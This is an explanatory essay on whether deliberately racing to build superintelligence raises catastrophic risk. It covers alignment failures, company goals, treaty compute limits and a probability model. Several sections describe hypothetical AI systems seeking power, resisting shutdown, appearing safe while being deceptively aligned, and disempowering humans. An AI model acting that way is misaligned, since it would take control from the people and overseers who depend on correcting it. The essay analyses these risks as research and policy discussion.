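# Does deliberately racing to build superintelligence raise catastrophic risk?

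## Superintelligence and the groups that say they are building it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. It remains hypothetical, but several companies say they intend to build it. Some researchers think it could end human control over the future or cause human extinction. Among people who share that worry, some think that trying to build superintelligence makes disaster more likely, because it brings the technology sooner and makes developers race each other. Others reply that ordinary commercial work on AI would produce superintelligence anyway, and that it would be better for a careful developer to build it first.

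### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level, and it must also be broad. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, but they don't count as superintelligent because they can do nothing else. The word doesn't imply consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments about catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) suggest that "supercapability" would be a better label, since the arguments depend only on how good a system is at tasks that help it gain power.

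Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system is misaligned if it does a job badly because it is pursuing something other than what people asked for, rather than because it lacks skill. Misalignment gets more serious as the system becomes more skilled.

Catastrophe here means human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Bales and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include any globally devastating harm. A disaster caused by an AI system that killed millions, but from which the world recovered, would be a catastrophe under their definition but not under the narrower one used here.

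### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. This penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

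The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer does not specify how to carry out the task, so the model learns its own way to get a good score.

Developers therefore choose the data, the size of the network, the amount of computing and the reward, but they don't specify which abilities the model will have. They can see from a falling penalty that the model is getting better at predicting text, but not whether it can now find a flaw in a bank's software. They have to test for such abilities once the model exists, and they mostly find the ones they thought to look for. So a company can honestly say that it never aimed for an ability its model turns out to have.

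### Why some researchers expect catastrophe, and why others doubt it

The same method explains why alignment might fail. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which reinforcement learning goes wrong, both with examples from simple games. The first is reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. The designers of a boat-racing system rewarded it for points, which seemed a fair stand-in for winning, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points forever. The second is goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when nothing is obviously wrong with the reward. Training produces a tendency that looks right in every situation the system has met but doesn't serve the intended goal in a new one. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields as protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters,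 it wasted effort by continuing to collect shields.

A boat going in circles harms nobody, so the argument for catastrophe also depends on the system seeking power. Its proponents appeal to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that certain subgoals help with a very wide range of final goals. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs, and it can prove nothing once someone has switched it off. So a system with a harmless-sounding goal has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

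A group might also succeed in building superintelligence. Such a system could outdo people at persuasion, weapons design or stock trading. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be many such systems, and people may voluntarily hand over power to them because they are useful, for example by giving them control of military drones. If the systems then compete with humans for resources, or disempower humans to stop them from interfering, the result could be catastrophic.

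The argument so far applies however the superintelligence came about. A misaligned system that emerged from a customer-service product would have the same reasons to seek power as one from a laboratory with superintelligence in its name. Intentions and rivalry matter only to the question of why anybody would build and release something so dangerous. Bales and colleagues offer three answers. Some people will not take the danger seriously. Competition between companies and between governments rewards speed and may leave too little attention for safety. And a system might appear safe during development but turn dangerous after release, a problem called deceptive alignment.

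Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. The simplest objection, which Bales and colleagues trace to Steven Pinker, is that the people who design these systems do not want to die, and that causing a catastrophe would also be bad for business. This is reassuring only if developers can foresee misalignment. The examples of the boat and the shields suggest that they may not be able to, and deceptive alignment would make it even harder.

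The idea that a highly intelligent machine could pursue an arbitrary goal rests on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to this idea. They accept the thesis for intelligence understood only as skill at finding means to ends, but argue that a system able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that this reflection would push it towards rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that plenty of people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

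Ben Goertzel raises a stronger objection. He argues that future systems will not have goals drawn at random, because training data, human intentions and technical limits will constrain them. Instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with most conceivable goals, could then be true but irrelevant. Bales and colleagues accept that the case for danger would be stronger if its proponents spent more effort on the goals that real training is likely to produce. Peter Salib specifically doubts that self-improvement would be a common subgoal, since an AI that cannot control the goals of its improved successor has a reason to avoid creating one.

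Eric Drexler argues that developers could build very capable AI systems without giving them goals. Joe Carlsmith replies that systems with goals are better at complicated work in the real world, so developers will want them, or training will produce them even if developers don't ask for them. Developers have since moved a long way in the direction Carlsmith described and now sell models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, though Drexler may still be right that very capable systems without goals are possible.

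Estimates of the risk vary enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky treats extinction as the default result of advanced AI. Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, gives a 10–20% probability that advanced AI wipes out humanity. David Thorstad questions whether the danger is even that high. These estimates reflect how convincing informed people find an argument about a machine that nobody has built, rather than a measurement, so they justify taking the danger seriously without settling its size. OpenAI takes it seriously at least in words, having called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025.

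### From a speculation to a company goal

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies that say they are building it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, about a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about that condition. It supplied the definition of superintelligence that most writers in the field still use and brought the control problem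 to a wide audience, including some readers in Silicon Valley.

In his 2017 paper *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, identified 45 research projects in 30 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An update that Baum wrote with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy in 2020 listed 72 projects in 37 countries, but the first survey had missed some of these, so the growth was smaller than the totals suggest. AGI is a lower target than superintelligence, and many of the projects were small academic efforts with no prospect of training a large model. The surveys do show that the open pursuit of AGI was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

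At the start of 2024, the leading companies still mostly spoke of AGI. Bales and colleagues quote the Google DeepMind and OpenAI websites from that time, both of which gave AGI as the goal. Over the next two years, it became normal for large companies to announce that they were aiming for superintelligence, and by October 2025 this goal was familiar enough for a public Statement on Superintelligence to call for a prohibition on developing it.

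Four of the bodies that now state the aim have large businesses to pay for it:

- **OpenAI** dates from December 2015 and still gives AGI that benefits all of humanity as its mission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." Sales of ChatGPT and outside investors fund the work.
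- **Meta**, the owner of Facebook, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. It had just paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, a month later, set the goal of a superintelligence for everyone, which would help each person with their own aims.
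- **Microsoft** announced its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs it, promised in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* systems that serve people and work within limits, with medical diagnosis among the early targets. That is a good deal more modest than what Good or Bostrom had in mind.
- **Alibaba**, the Chinese commerce and cloud company, dates from 1999. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that artificial superintelligence was the final goal. The company had pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

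Dedicated groups, which have few or no products, are far smaller. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Fortune, 2024). On its website, SSI describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says that having nothing else to sell protects it from commercial pressure. Gross left a year later, and Sutskever became chief executive.

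Despite its lack of revenue, SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The same article found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, or more than $200 million raised for each of them. Nvidia took a substantial stake that month, and Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Press reports put the investment at $5 billion, but the companies did not disclose the amount. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

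Newer start-ups have made similar announcements. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024 with the stated aim of building superintelligent autonomous systems. The company raised $2 billion in October 2025. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in early 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that hopes to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

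A list like this is a rough guide to what each company is doing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic train models as capable as anyone's, but they are missing largely because DeepMind's stated goal is AGI and Anthropic prefers to speak of "powerful" or "transformative" AI. Announcing superintelligence as a goal also helps a company recruit and raise money, regardless of what it is working on. At OpenAI and Meta, the model that is supposed to lead to superintelligence also answers customers' questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spending goes to each purpose. The two are clearly separate only at a company such as SSI, which has no products on sale.

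### A second meaning of the word, and the state of the technology

The meaning of "superintelligence" has become less clear since September 2026. On 29 September, hours after company heads signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, President Donald Trump issued an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, including a spam filter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that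 Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering the state's own agencies to keep the old term.

The two uses are easy to confuse, which matters for any claim about a race. The slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" appears on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The programmes listed under it include faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models, and a competition for schoolchildren, which together form a policy of leading in AI generally. That policy may well speed up the arrival of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the slogan is not evidence that the government has decided to build one. In the technology industry, the term is usually written as one word without capitals and keeps its older meaning.

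No public model fits that older meaning as of December 2026, though the strongest, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, already outperform most specialists on many hard software and mathematics tasks. In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but also that they might not.

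## What counts as deliberate pursuit and what counts as accident

A company that builds superintelligence may have been trying to, may have known it was a possible result of building something else, such as a better programming assistant, or may have had no idea it could happen. Critics of OpenAI, Meta and the other companies that have announced superintelligence as a goal say that trying to build it is more dangerous than reaching it in one of the other ways, so it matters how to tell these cases apart.

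Deliberate pursuit is work whose stated or actual goal is to build superintelligence, so it includes developers that have the goal but don't advertise it. Side-effect arrival happens when developers reach superintelligence through capability gains they sought for other ends. Side-effect arrival that nobody foresaw is also accidental emergence.

Work counts as deliberate pursuit of superintelligence if the developer would stop doing it on learning for certain that it would never lead there. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would have no reason to carry on, whereas a company that sells translation software would change almost nothing. Most large AI companies are somewhere in between. They would keep selling their models but might cancel some of their most expensive training runs, and those runs count as deliberate pursuit.

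Whether a side effect comes as a surprise depends on what people believed beforehand. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have all heard the warnings about superintelligence, and the heads of several have issued their own. It seems unlikely that one of these companies could build it without anyone there having considered the possibility. They could still be badly wrong about the timing, for example by expecting superintelligence in ten years and getting it from the next training run.

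### Meaning to build it and meaning to do harm

Several researchers have classified AI risks by intent, mostly according to whether somebody meant to do harm. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight categories, by timing (before or after release) and by cause (somebody's purpose, a mistake, the environment or the system itself). In this taxonomy, "on purpose" means malevolent design, and the examples include military robots, intelligent computer viruses and a saboteur who alters a system during development.

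A group such as SSI, which wants its superintelligence to be safe, would not belong under that heading. If it failed, that would count as a mistake, or as the system's own doing if the system had become dangerous by improving itself. The same would apply to a firm that accidentally created superintelligence while writing accounting software, so the grid can't separate deliberate pursuit from accidental emergence. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from other publications, nevertheless used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

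*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). "Intentional" again refers to harm, and the paper's opening example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. A well-meaning superintelligence project could cause a catastrophe in any of the other three ways. It might cut corners to keep up with competitors, fail to prevent the theft of a model, or lose control of a system more intelligent than its makers.

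The word "accident" causes a similar confusion. In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Krueger (2023) objected to calling a technology's expected dangers accidents: "A known side-effect is not an accident." Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. His example was a driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, which is an accident anyone could have predicted. Byrnes wanted a word for cases where an AI system kills everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that. Rob Bensinger would even include cases where a would-be dictator fails to align the AI, since it makes no difference what someone wanted to do with a system they can't control.

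This is partly a disagreement about connotations, but it contains two real distinctions. Byrnes and Bensinger ask whether anyone wanted the catastrophe, and Krueger asks whether anyone could foresee it. Whether anyone wanted the superintelligence is a separate question. A company can deliberately build superintelligence and then cause a catastrophe it tried hard to avoid. Most people who worry about deliberate pursuit have this case in mind, and almost nobody suspects OpenAI or SSI of wanting to end the world.

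### Whose intention?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, raised a different objection to sorting risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last cause in a chain, either the person who misused a system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed a third, structural perspective that covers the incentives and pressures people were under.

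Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had at first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

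Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the level of risk about the same. If this is true of superintelligence, the effect of giving up the goal depends heavily on who gives it up. If OpenAI abandoned it tomorrow, some of its researchers and investors would probably move to a rival, and superintelligence might arrive at nearly the same time. If every developer abandoned it, superintelligence could arrive much later. So deliberate pursuit across the industry might be dangerous even though no single company could reduce the danger much by stopping.

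There may also be no intention to find. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, criticise Yampolskiy for presuming that the creators of a system share a single purpose, when harm could come from many systems built by different people for different ends. Their own classification consists of up to five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the problem is diffusion of responsibility.
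2. Did the group expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did it expect a substantial risk? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did it intend harm? If not, this is "willful indifference".
5. Was it acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from the criminal kind.

This scheme comes much closer to separating deliberate pursuit from accident. A laboratory that stumbled on superintelligence would fall under the second question, and a company that pursued it believing all would be well would fall under the third. The fourth question is less satisfactory. Since OpenAI has acknowledged the danger, a disaster it caused would count as wilful indifference, which Critch and Russell describe as allowing harm as a side effect of a goal like profit or influence. That description poorly fits a developer that spent heavily on preventing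 the harm and failed, but the scheme has no other category for one.

### Aiming and racing

The phrase "racing to build superintelligence" combines a race with a goal. A race is a contest in which each developer gains by arriving before its rivals. Developers can race toward other goals, and at least in principle they can pursue superintelligence without such a contest.

Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which competition between companies leads to catastrophe, although nobody tries to build a superintelligence or wants one. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their own work. One company adds a version that can write software, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Firms that insist on keeping human workers can't match the prices of automated firms, and most of them close or automate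 too. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web". The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share, which their software learned from human executives, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people depend on. By the time everyone agrees that this has to stop, people rely on the companies too much to shut them down easily. The story assumes that regulators fail for years.

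The opposite combination would need a single developer without competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions something similar. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and suggest that one condition for ending the halt could be a cautious development project under global monitoring.

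| | With rivals | Without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Aiming at superintelligence** | OpenAI and Meta, which both state the goal and compete for researchers, money and users | A single project under global monitoring, after a long halt |
| **Not aiming at it** | The automated companies of the production web | A laboratory with no competitors, whose drug-discovery model unexpectedly turns out to be superintelligent |

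Someone who objects to the goal itself is comparing the table's top and bottom rows, while someone who objects to competition is comparing its columns. Evidence for one objection doesn't necessarily support the other. For instance, a study showing that rivals neglect safety would count against the production web as much as against OpenAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction by treating race dynamics separately from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

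The goal of building superintelligence and the rivalry between developers tend to reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen even without him. A developer that reasons this way adopts the goal because it has rivals, and then becomes another rival to everyone else. This may be why all the real examples have both the goal and rivals. SSI has no customers to compete for, but it still competes for researchers and computing power, and it would presumably care if another developer finished first.

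### Some hard cases

Suppose a firm sells AI agents that write software, and its researchers use the same agents to build its next model. This is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, and many people expect it to be the quickest route to superintelligence. The firm also has ordinary commercial reasons for it, since engineers are expensive and customers want a better agent. If its managers know this might lead to superintelligence and continue for the sake of sales, superintelligence would be a foreseen side effect. The firm starts to look like it is pursuing superintelligence deliberately when it gives up sales for faster research, for example by reserving its best agents for its own staff although customers would pay for them. Even that isn't conclusive, because a firm might do the same to have a better product next year.

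A laboratory might put "superintelligence" on its website and change nothing else. Under the definition above, that stated goal counts as pursuing superintelligence. This may seem too strict, but the slogan may attract money and researchers and make rivals hurry. If it does none of these things, it doesn't affect when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic presents the reverse problem because it mostly avoids the word. Counting announcements is therefore a poor way to measure deliberate pursuit.

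A group with no product is the easiest to classify, because no customer has asked for its work. SSI would stay in the same category if it began selling a language model to fund its research, as long as its goal didn't change. Despite that clear goal, SSI's few dozen people might do less to bring superintelligence closer than a cloud company that only wants to rent out more computers.

### Why proposed rules rely on capability and computing power

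Given these difficulties, a rule against intending to build superintelligence would be hard to enforce. The best-known demand for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), instead calls for a prohibition on developing it. The prohibition would end only once most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the project. In its introduction, the statement criticizes many leading companies for their "stated goal" of building superintelligence, but the prohibition would cover development for any reason.

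The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, counts 71,390 signatures for the statement, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Among the first signatories were the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A group this varied can agree on a sentence more easily than on a law. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gives no details of how a moratorium would work, and Scott Alexander and others replied that a consensus encourages people to work them out. One missing detail is how an inspector could tell whether a company was developing a superintelligence or just a better chatbot.

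At the same time, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of the 2,000 American adults polled, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which contains the full results, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

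The poll's wording probably affected the results more than sampling error did. Before answering, respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". They also read that its supporters expect enormous benefits and its critics extreme risks. Few people have settled opinions about superintelligence, so answers given right after such a description may not be very stable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of racing. But 16% of respondents were content for superhuman AI to come through normal business processes or as quickly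 as possible, and another 16% had mixed views. Most respondents (59%) thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop it. The poll is decent evidence that Americans want caution, but nobody asked respondents whether they would mind superintelligence less if it arrived as a side effect.

Scher and colleagues supply the details in a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The first article forbids governments to develop superintelligence or to "seek to develop" it. To cover accidents as well as deliberate pursuit, it also forbids any activity that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. The commentary contrasts this with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which applies only to lasers specifically designed to blind people and so doesn't prevent anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Scher and colleagues want to prevent accidents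 because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

They define superintelligence by what it can do, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This creates a practical problem, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a ban that applies only once the model exists may come too late. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but settle for the amount of computing used in training as a substitute that inspectors can measure. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetical step:

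- Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Larger runs would be illegal, as would further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To stop people from training in secret, the treaty would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴.

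Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, and it gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, so they also want to restrict research into better training methods. These restrictions would again depend on the effect of the research rather than its purpose. Research on medical diagnosis could continue if it did not advance general capabilities, while a discovery that made training much cheaper would be restricted even if the researcher had only wanted to save electricity. Governments would have to set up a secure way for people to report such discoveries when they made them by accident.

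Intent is still relevant in two places. If a developer exceeds the computing limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it was aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. A footnote also suggests that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence. This approach is reasonable because intent matters when deciding how severely to punish someone, but a treaty that required proof of intent before anyone could act would be easy to evade and could not address superintelligence that emerged by accident.

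American legislators have taken a similar approach. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Because this definition is hard to apply in advance, the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. It is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

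So the case for such rules doesn't depend on deliberate pursuit being worse than the alternative. That comparison matters more for other decisions, such as whether to found, fund or join a group like SSI, or whether to press companies to drop the goal while they continue to sell AI.

### The claim in exact terms

Let A be the date on which superintelligence arrives. Let S be the date of safety readiness, the point at which methods exist that would make a superintelligence acceptably safe. The claim is that deliberate pursuit makes it more likely that A comes before S:

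P(A < S with deliberate pursuit) > P(A < S without it)

"Without it" means a world in which companies keep improving and selling AI for ordinary commercial reasons, not one in which they stop. Comparing deliberate pursuit with a complete halt would replace the claim with a different one that is much easier to defend.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without deliberate pursuit A is on average 10 years away with a standard deviation of 4 years, and S is on average 12 years away with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent, the gap S − A is also normal, with a mean of 12 − 10 = 2 years and a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 years. Superintelligence comes too early whenever the gap is positive. The probability of that is Φ(2/6.4), or about 62%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

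| | Average A | Average S | Chance that A comes before S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate pursuit | 10 years | 12 years | 62% |
| Pursuit brings A forward by 3 years | 7 years | 12 years | 78% |
| It also brings S forward by 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 62% |
| It brings S forward by 4 years instead | 7 years | 8 years | 56% |

Bringing superintelligence forward by three years raises the probability of catastrophe by 16 percentage points if safety research doesn't speed up too. If safety research also moves forward by three years, the probability stays the same, and if it moves forward by four, deliberate pursuit lowers the probability. The argument against a company therefore has to show that it brings superintelligence forward by more than it brings safety research forward.

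The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. A and S are probably not independent, because some discoveries would help with both. If their correlation is 0.5, the first two figures become 67% and 86%, so the same three years matter slightly more. The three years matter far less if safety readiness is on average 30 years away, because A then comes first with a probability above 99.9% whether it is 7 or 10 years away on average. Someone who believes this has good reason to want a decades-long halt, but little reason to care whether superintelligence arrives through deliberate pursuit or ordinary commerce.

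Arriving before S also doesn't guarantee catastrophe, because a developer might be lucky and build a safe system without knowing how to guarantee it. Arriving after S isn't perfectly safe either. A developer might not use the methods that exist, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a group in control of a fully aligned system could use it to take over the world. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if A comes first and 5% otherwise. The move from 62% to 78% then raises the overall chance of catastrophe from about 21% to about 25%. But greater care by the developers who pursue superintelligence could offset that increase. If it cut the 30% to 24%, the total would fall to about 20%, slightly below where it began.

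The argument that deliberate pursuit makes catastrophe more likely therefore has these premises:

- **Superintelligence could arrive as a side effect.** If it couldn't, deliberate pursuit would be responsible for all of the danger and there would be nothing to compare. The sooner it would arrive anyway, the less difference the goal can make.
- **Aiming at superintelligence brings it sooner.** A company might announce the goal and have no effect on A, or even waste money that others would have spent better.
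- **Safety readiness does not come forward by as much.** Without this premise, an earlier arrival would be no more dangerous than a later one.
- **Competition does not make developers safer on balance.** The argument is stronger if competition makes them hurry further or skip precautions that they know how to take.
- **The developers who aim at superintelligence are not so careful that this makes up for the lost time.** SSI's founders, who hoped to escape commercial pressure, would reject this premise.

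## Whether superintelligence could arrive as a side effect

If every developer gave up the goal of superintelligence but kept improving and selling AI, superintelligence might still arrive, probably later. It might be either more or less dangerous than if they had pursued it deliberately.

### The argument that somebody would build it on purpose first

In the LessWrong post *AI origin question*, hairyfigment (2015) asked how AGI might arise if no smart people were working on AI safety. Suggestions included an improved Siri, programs that write spam or trade shares, an artificial programmer, and a system that searches data for threats to national security. A commenter, Manfred, replied that people who knew enough to make one of these programs generally intelligent by mistake would also know enough to do it intentionally. Manfred therefore expected AGI to come from someone trying to create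 it.

The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. It needs three premises:

- Knowledge that is enough to build superintelligence by mistake is also enough to build it on purpose.
- When that knowledge becomes available, somebody with the means to use it is already trying.
- Whoever is trying will get there before anyone who isn't.

In reply, hairyfigment asked whether someone would have used the knowledge to make a lot of money before it was "knowably sufficient" for AGI. This is a good objection, because a method can work before anyone knows that it does. A company might combine familiar techniques in an unusually large training run for a sales assistant and get something far more capable than it expected. Others could have done the same on purpose only if they had guessed that this combination was the right one to try.

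Language models developed in a similar way. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's models, and tested it mainly on translation. A year later, OpenAI, which already had AGI as its goal, used the design for its first GPT model. OpenAI's quick adoption of the transformer supports Manfred's conclusion, although the example also shows that people who aren't pursuing AGI can do much of the work.

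The claim that somebody is already trying looked weaker in 2015 than it does now. In the same discussion, hairyfigment remarked that the people then trying to build AGI seemed like kooks, without much support from respectable institutions. The founders of OpenAI announced their company the following month. Today some of the richest companies in the world are trying, and they have the customers and computing power that a small dedicated group might lack. If superintelligence comes in the next few years, it will probably come from a company that is trying to build it.

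But Manfred's argument gives no reason to think that superintelligence would never arrive without deliberate pursuit. It makes accidents look unlikely because somebody who is trying to build superintelligence would get there first. If everyone stopped trying, companies would still learn more about AI as they improved their products, and they might eventually know enough to build superintelligence by mistake.

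### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how superintelligence could arrive without anyone building a machine that resembles a superintelligent mind. In slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI research and development consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks. Companies will therefore automate more and more of the research that produces AI, and the technology will improve itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, a body of systems that can together do any task and develop new services as needed. General intelligence then belongs to the whole process of developing services, and no single system needs to have it.

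On the AI Alignment Forum, Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Even superintelligent translation, which requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, would count as a service. Drexler doesn't deny that companies could also build agents with goals of their own. According to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he treats these agents as one class of product among others and doesn't think progress depends on them.

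Together, such services would amount to superintelligence, and companies could have built each one for an ordinary commercial reason. The account is also fairly reassuring about the danger, because money or power would be of little use to a translation service that finishes its job and stops.

The main objection is that customers will pay for generality and autonomy. Narrow services might do all the productive work in an economy, but someone who just wants to be richer would still prefer a single agent that finds its own ways to make money with little supervision. General models are also convenient for developers, who can improve one product instead of hundreds.

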